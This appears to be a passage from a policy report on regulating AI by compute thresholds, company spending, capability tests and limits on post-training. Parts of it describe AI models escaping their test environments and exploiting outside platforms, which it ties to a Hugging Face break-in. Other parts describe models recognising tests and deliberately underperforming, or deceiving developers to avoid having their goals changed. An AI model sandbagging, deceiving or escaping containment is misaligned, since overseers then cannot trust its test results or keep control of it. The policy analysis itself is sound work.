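The announcement cites dozens of recent incidents to justify these measures. In those incidents, models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms, a description that fits the Hugging Face break-in. The proposals would fill the gap in SB 53 that the break-in exposed, because testing during training and broader reporting would apply whether or not anyone was hurt.

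None of the listed proposals changes the 10^26 threshold. Standards for "all AI companies" might make it less important, and taken literally they would cover even a company that only fine-tunes small models. But independent testers could hardly check all of every company's fine-tunes, so a bill based on the report would need a way to choose which models to test, and compute is the obvious candidate.

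SB 53 separately requires the California Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the Act's definitions, including the 10^26 line. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the aim is that "frontier model" should apply to foundation models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". McCandlish's disclosure, four weeks before the deadline, is direct evidence that the definition no longer does this reliably. The department must also consider thresholds in international standards and federal law, and align with a federal definition as far as the Act's purposes allow.

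The department can only recommend changes to the definitions, and the legislature decides whether to make them. FPF explains that an early draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general change the definitions by regulation, but the legislature removed that power. Moses says that California bills usually take effect the January after they pass, and that acting sooner generally requires a two-thirds vote or emergency powers. With a sixfold annual fall in the compute needed for a given capability, a threshold that was right when the department recommended it could be several times too high by the time it became law.

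### The dispute in Congress over 10^25

Congress could make the state definitions irrelevant. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that they took the bill from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act.

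In October *Politico* published a leaked draft of a rival bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) compared it with the FRONTIER Act. Both bills would have independent evaluators assess companies for catastrophic risk, and both would override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The FRONTIER Act would license the evaluators, while Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a dangerous model, and the court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators.

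Anthropic's draft sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^25 FLOP, the figure the company had recommended since June. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked this in a post on 17 October. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as drafted "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

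The word "eventually" is fair on cost. A run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million in computing time in 2024. If chips deliver 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, the same run will cost about $1.3 million in 2029, which many start-ups could afford. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects about twice as many models above 10^25 FLOP as above 10^26 by the end of 2028.

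But most start-ups fine-tune existing large models rather than train their own from scratch, and whether a 10^25 rule covered them would depend on how the law treated the base model's compute. Under wording like California's, a company that fine-tuned a very large open model would not become a frontier developer, because it had not used the base model's compute itself. Small companies that did train large models from scratch would avoid the heavier duties under a revenue test like California's, but they would still have to publish basic facts about their models and report serious incidents. Sacks's objection is therefore stronger against a compute threshold alone than against one with these two limits, both of which are in SB 53.

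A federal law worded like California's would also exclude cheap fine-tunes. Sacks and Anthropic disagree over models that cost millions of dollars to train, but under either side's figure the law would not cover a model tuned for $500 unless its base model was above the line.

Hashim also objects to the rigidity of Anthropic's draft. Under it, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, so with state laws overridden, only a new act of Congress could strengthen the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation concerned with AI auditing, argued that a federal law that overrides the states should at least be able to change over time. This matters especially for a compute threshold, which starts to go out of date as soon as legislators choose it. After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs conceded that the language on state laws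 was not precise enough and promised to revise it.

The rival bill may not keep the override either. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November Trahan released an updated FRONTIER Act with a federal floor and a new category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement. A floor normally leaves states free to add stricter rules, which would let California set a lower compute threshold than Congress did.

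## Alternatives: capability triggers, company size and limits on post-training

Lowering the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP changes which large developers a law covers, but a cheap fine-tune of a small model uses far less compute than either threshold. Several proposals therefore use a different trigger, such as a model's test results, its developer's spending or the compute used after pretraining.

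Suppose someone downloads an open model, spends $5,000 on reinforcement learning and ends up with a model that matches the frontier at one dangerous task, such as breaking into company networks. At $2 per GPU-hour, $5,000 buys 2,500 hours on H100 chips, or at most 9 × 10^21 FLOP, about a thousandth of the European threshold. None of the fine-tunes described earlier went this far. The cheap ones did well at maths, email search and similar work, and OpenAI's much better-funded attempt with gpt-oss did not match o3 at hacking. Still, compute thresholds handle this case worst, so an alternative should be judged by whether it would catch such a model, what that would cost and who would have to act.

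### Triggers based on what a model can do

A capability-based trigger imposes duties based on what a model can do in tests, regardless of its training compute. AI companies already have such triggers in their own safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes levels of dangerous capability in advance and requires matching safeguards for any model that reaches one.

The framework's "Critical" level in cybersecurity is an example of a test result creating a duty. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might reach that level. OpenAI was already tightening security in its research environments and extending its monitoring of models' reasoning. The new monitoring added about 20% to the compute required, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its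 safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. After further tests, OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model, given suitable tools and access, can discover new security flaws and turn them into attacks on many well-defended systems without step-by-step human direction. Astra was the first OpenAI model to meet this description, which meant the company's policy required stronger safeguards for it.

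The description does not refer to training compute, so it would also cover a $5,000 fine-tune that could do the same. But OpenAI wrote the policy and can change it. Constantin reports that the company was rewriting the framework that August. The advocacy group ARI complains that over the past two years all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises, and that no outside standard prevented this. A law could set the definitions instead of leaving them to the companies. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct CAISI, the American government's AI testing institute, to write a "dynamic definition" of frontier models based on the capabilities relevant to the risks.

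A law of this kind could cover the model in the example, but someone would have to test the model first, and its developer has little reason to. A criminal will not submit a hacking tool for evaluation, and a small company may not know how to evaluate one. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) add in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that developers have an incentive not to look for dangerous properties if finding one would bring them under regulation. Lawmakers could make the tests compulsory, but they would then need another rule for who has to run them, most obviously one based on compute or company size.

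The cost of testing varies widely. The British institute estimates that each attempt at its simulated corporate network costs $46 with the open model GLM-5.2. Ten attempts would cost about $460, which is cheap even for someone who spent only $5,000 on training. A detailed outside investigation costs far more. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in used $400,000 worth of tokens, with credits supplied by OpenAI. That is 80 times the price of the fine-tune. California plans to certify independent verifiers by 2028, and someone will have to pay for their work too.

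Capability tests also give their results late, after at least some of the training is done. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that they would prefer to limit training according to what the finished system can do, but nobody can confidently predict this in advance, so they use compute as a substitute. The developer of a large model can at least test it repeatedly during months of training, but the $5,000 run would take less than a week on 16 chips, and its developer could post the model online the day it finished.

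The choice of test also matters. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that governments track progress with a single index such as Epoch AI's, ideally including private tests that companies cannot train for. This suits its aim of slowing the most capable general models. But a narrow fine-tune might barely raise a model's score on such an index, or might even lower it, since ether0 lost much of its general ability when it was trained for chemistry. Catching the model in the example would require a separate test for each dangerous field.

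Finally, a capable model might recognise a test and deliberately do badly. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention early experiments suggesting that advanced models may deceive their developers to avoid having their goals changed, though researchers disagree about how well this predicts the models' behaviour in ordinary use. Testers can partly counter deliberate underperformance with reinforcement learning, since rewarding a model's occasional successes should bring out its real ability. This doesn't work if the model never succeeds, and testers then cannot tell whether it is holding back or is unable to do the task.

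### Testing open models before their release

Many of these difficulties are smaller if the developer of the base model tests it before releasing its parameters. That developer is easy to identify, usually has money and skilled staff, and can test once on behalf of everyone who will later fine-tune the model. The test has to include fine-tuning, as OpenAI's test of gpt-oss did. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) likewise defines catastrophically dangerous models to include any model that someone could modify to cause catastrophic harm.

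Testing has to come before release because nobody can recall an open model. Barnett notes that the parameters of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A developer that deleted every copy of a model might be unable to prove it. Controlling use is also harder than controlling training, since a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few.

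The cost of testing depends on how strong an attacker the test assumes. OpenAI assumed one with at least $1 million for computing, 200 times the $5,000 in the example. Epoch AI had identified 201 models above 10^23 FLOP by July 2025, and testing each of them on OpenAI's scale would cost about $200 million. With $5,000 of computing per test, the total would be about $1 million per dangerous field, plus labour. The cheaper tests would directly address the question in the example, but they could miss what a richer or more skilled attacker might achieve.

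Even a thorough test goes out of date, because it can use only the training methods and teacher models that exist when the model comes out. A year later, someone may distil a much stronger teacher into the same base model. The s1 team did something similar on a small scale by replacing Gemini's reasoning traces with DeepSeek-R1's. Testing before release also doesn't help with models that are already public, or with developers in countries that don't require it.

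If the test finds a dangerous ability, the developer has to find a way to remove it or keep the model's parameters private. If the parameters stay private, honest users can't run and adapt the model themselves. This drawback of the rule may be justified for a model that could help cause mass casualties, but it would be hard to defend after a doubtful test result.

### Lower thresholds for particular fields

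Another option is to keep compute as the trigger but lower the threshold for the most worrying fields. The American executive order of October 2023, since revoked, did this for biology by setting a threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA and protein sequences. Neither the EU's Act nor California's SB 53 has a comparable threshold for biology. Both require developers of large general models to consider biological danger among other risks.

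The biological threshold of 10^23 FLOP would not have covered the $5,000 fine-tune even if its task had been biological, because the run used less than a tenth of that compute. Adding the base model's compute might bring the total above 10^23 FLOP, but a language model fine-tuned on laboratory questions would still not be covered, because it learned mainly from ordinary text. Specialised biology models can also fall below the threshold. The protein model AlphaFold took about 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of that amount.

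Lowering the threshold to 10^20 FLOP would bring in models like AlphaFold, but that much computation now costs about $56 on H100 chips, so the rule would also cover much routine university research. Regulators would have to sort through the reports.

Hacking is even harder to define by its training data. DNA sequences are easy to recognise, but largely the same code and exercises teach a model to attack software and to defend it. A regulator would have to judge what a developer meant to do with the model. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues lets officials make judgements of that kind, but mostly to relax the rules. They could let medical technology and self-driving vehicles exceed the general limits, under supervision.

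### Regulating companies by their spending

Entity-based regulation imposes duties on a company because of its size or spending, and covers its activities as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan make the best-known case for it. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier.

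Their first argument is that training compute had already become a poor guide. In September 2024, shortly before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released a preview of o1 and the much smaller o1-mini. Both models improved mainly through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in maths and programming, although its training almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP.

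They also expect training compute to become harder to define. When a developer restarts a failed run from a saved copy, it is unclear whether the repeated work should count twice. If a model keeps learning after release, all the computation spent on running it might count as training. It is also unclear whether a small model should inherit the legal status of a very large model that discovered a better design for it. Legislators could answer these questions, but states might answer them differently, and companies would have reason to arrange their training to stay below the threshold. A company's spending is easier to track and changes less from month to month.

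Another argument is that some dangers don't come from any single model. A company might let a rival government steal a valuable training method, fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems, or run dozens of small models together as a more capable group. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks. Regulators can approve each medicine individually because it rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but they supervise the bank itself because a failure inside it can make a safe financial product risky overnight.

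This approach also avoids having to decide when a modified model becomes a new one, which is the question behind the EU's one-third rule. A covered company could report at regular intervals on any dangerous capabilities it had found in the models it was training or using, whether or not they counted as new. A company might try to stay below the limit by splitting its spending among subsidiaries, but courts already deal with similar tricks in banking and labour law.

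The approach excludes the $5,000 fine-tune by design, since the spending limit is 200,000 times higher. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave narrow systems out of their proposal and accept that it may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They write that "we do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate those models. Lowering the limit far enough to catch the fine-tune would defeat the proposal's purpose, because one of its main attractions is that it avoids burdening small companies.

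The proposal can still help indirectly, by covering the small models of large companies. OpenAI probably trained gpt-oss-120b with less than 10^25 FLOP, but the company spends far more than $1 billion a year, so a law that regulates large companies could require it to test such a model for malicious fine-tuning before release. The law would also cover the Claude models that Anthropic trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. It might not cover an open model from a small or foreign developer.

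Michigan's House Bill 4668 sets lower limits. It covers any company that has spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. Even the $5 million limit is a thousand times the cost of the fine-tune.

Lawfare reports that the American executive branch is considering another way to regulate companies, through a self-regulatory organisation for AI. Its rules would have the force of law for all frontier developers, who could appeal its decisions to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. The organisation could write detailed rules for tests and open releases. But someone fine-tuning a model for $5,000 would not be a frontier developer, so the organisation could affect them only through its rules for whoever made the base model.

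### Limits on post-training

Post-training is the general name for all training after pretraining, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A direct limit on it looks like the natural answer to cheap fine-tunes. The most detailed proposal is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California who believe that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead a coalition with these rules:

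- **Above 10^24 FLOP:** no new training run may take place.
- **Above 10^23 FLOP:** no post-training run may take place.
- **Above 10^22 FLOP:** a run needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only approved techniques.
- **Below 10^22 FLOP:** a run needs no approval and no monitoring.

The post-training limit exists because of models that people can already download. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. No treaty could stop people from running the open ones, but governments could still prevent large modifications. The draft therefore treats any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training.

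The authors calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, using 8-bit arithmetic at half the rated speed. That is about 2,800 chip-hours, or $5,600 at $2 an hour. The $5,000 run is therefore just below the lowest line, and the post-training limit corresponds to about $56,000. Half the 8-bit speed is about the same as the full 16-bit speed used in the earlier upper estimates, so the two sets of figures are comparable:

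| Run | FLOP, at most | Treatment under the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| ART·E, one run | 8.6 × 10^19 | free |
| Snorkel's financial agent | 6.0 × 10^20 | free |
| DeepScaleR | 4.3 × 10^21 | free |
| The $5,000 example | 9 × 10^21 | free |
| VibeThinker-1.5B | 1.4 × 10^22 | may need approval |
| ether0, last stage | 1.3 × 10^23 | prohibited on this estimate |
| A million-dollar fine-tune | 1.8 × 10^24 | prohibited |

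The entry for ether0 depends heavily on how FLOP are counted. An estimate based on the number of tokens puts its last stage at only about 10^21 FLOP, which would leave it unrestricted. The draft defines FLOP by the operations performed, so an inspector would probably get a result closer to this lower figure, but a regulator who could see only chip-hours would get the higher one.

The limit would stop a million-dollar run but almost none of the cheap fine-tunes. To cover the $5,000 run, the approval threshold would have to be below 9 × 10^21 FLOP. A threshold of 10^21 FLOP, or about $560 of chip time, would cover that run and DeepScaleR but still miss ART·E and Snorkel's agent. Inspectors from two governments would then have to visit very many small academic and business projects, and a visit could easily cost more than the training.

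Small clusters of chips are another problem. The draft allows clusters of up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, because few individuals own that many and they cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues point out that such a cluster would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But at the same speed it would reach the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in 73 days, and a determined group could easily wait that long. The definitions also apply the limit to each run and don't say how to count several runs on the same model.

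Nobody could reliably find a cluster that size from outside. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the enforcement of such treaties into supervising known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. It concludes that finding hidden chips fails first as the compute needed for a violation falls. Satellites can reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. Sales records help more, but Epoch AI could trace only 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. The analysis leaves out gaming chips, which can also fine-tune small models.

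Better training methods would weaken the limits further. If the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls threefold a year, a fine-tune that takes 10^23 FLOP today will take less than 10^22 in a little over two years and will no longer need approval. Barnett cites estimates of the annual fall that range from threefold to sixtyfold. Scher and colleagues single out methods that make much better use of fine-tuning as a major risk to their treaty, partly because such methods could arrive with little warning. They therefore also want to restrict research into frontier training methods, though they acknowledge that such restrictions are controversial and normally a bad idea.

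Other proposals restrict post-training only at the largest companies. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. One option from Lifland and colleagues would make companies devote, for example, 70% of their compute to serving outside users and 25% to safety work whose code and results they publish. That would leave at most 5% for everything else, including reinforcement learning. The main gap in a limit on pretraining loss is that developers could get around it by doing more reinforcement learning. Both proposals would address this gap, but neither applies to someone fine-tuning a small model at home.

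### Combining the triggers

Lawmakers can combine these triggers, and a law's reach depends heavily on whether it requires all of them or any one of them. SB 53 takes the narrower route, since most of its requirements apply only above both its compute and its revenue thresholds, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains. The table uses the $1 billion spending limit from the company-based proposal to show the difference:

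| | Over 10^26 FLOP | Developer spends over $1 billion | Covered if both are required | Covered if either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | no | yes | no | yes |
| A Claude model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP | no | yes | no | yes |
| A model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP by a company that spends $300 million | yes | no | no | yes |
| The $5,000 fine-tune of a small model | no | no | no | no |

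An "either" rule would be a substantial improvement because it would again cover the large developers' efficient models. But it would also cover more companies, including the smaller ones that California's legislature wanted to exempt. No combination of the two triggers covers the cheap fine-tune, because it is small on both measures.

A compute threshold can also pick out which models to test for capabilities, as Heim and Koessler recommend. Ansari similarly calls compute thresholds a useful "pre-screen" that needs other rules behind it. The draft treaty combines the two steps, since its technical body could monitor a run above 10^22 FLOP and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

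SB 53 has the filter but only part of the second step. Legislators narrowed the bill by removing independent audits that would have started in 2030 and excluding foundation models below the compute threshold, according to a California Assembly analysis. Developers therefore do most of the testing themselves, under frameworks they write.

The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on the law, by Ziosi and other researchers, defends starting this way. According to the report, regulating early may lock in bad policy, but waiting leaves the public exposed. A law that makes companies disclose their evidence and lets the state check it should help legislators write better rules later. The report says California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and fuller information on serious incidents. It lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape the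 state's approach for years. That choice affects the state's evidence as well as safety, because if the state hears only from the largest developers, it will learn little about what others do with small open models.

To cover the $5,000 fine-tune, a combined scheme would have to select base models for testing by something other than their compute or their developer's size, such as the number of downloads or unusually high scores for a model's size. The European Commission can already designate a general-purpose model below its threshold, but it needs to know which models to look at, and government institutes could supply that information. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 shortly before its planned release. Ten attempts at a simulated network cost a few hundred dollars, so the institutes could afford to test many more models this way. They would also have to fine-tune each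 model to find out what capabilities it could gain. Finding a danger does not in itself give an institute the power to delay a release, so they would need a law that does.

### Controls on materials and defences against attack

All these rules require someone to decide which models or developers they cover. Other controls apply when a person tries to cause harm. A biological weapon, for example, requires physical materials as well as instructions. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. These checks work equally well against a user of a frontier model, a user of a $5,000 fine-tune and an expert without AI.

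The suppliers and their honest customers pay for these checks. The checks are much less useful if some suppliers do not take part, because a buyer can go to one of those. A buyer might also split an order among several companies or use a model to disguise a sequence. But unlike triggers based on compute, spending or test results, these checks give the seller a chance to stop the order even if nobody knew that the model existed.

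In cybersecurity, the equivalent is to repair flaws before attackers can use them. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox relied on the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it to users. Shortening that delay would protect users from both human attackers and any model. Software makers and the organisations that run old equipment would have to make the repairs. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that widespread dangerous capabilities would justify massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure, probably using frontier models, which should be especially good at defence.

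Cloud companies that host models can also watch for misuse. Ansari reviews 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting how people use AI and finds that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. This assessment assumes that the company running the model cooperates. Someone who runs a small fine-tune on their own chips doesn't need a hosting company, so hosting rules would mainly stop attackers who rent computing power or sell access to others.

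Scher and colleagues doubt that defences will be enough, because they think some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, will remain cheap to use and extremely hard to defend against. Even if defences eventually succeed, models may be able to attack systems before anyone has repaired them. Scher and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI far more capable than today's, but a small model that is good at hacking could also exploit this delay, since hospitals and local governments may take years to replace vulnerable equipment. Strict rules on who may possess or use capable models could reduce the danger in the meantime, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that such rules would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation.
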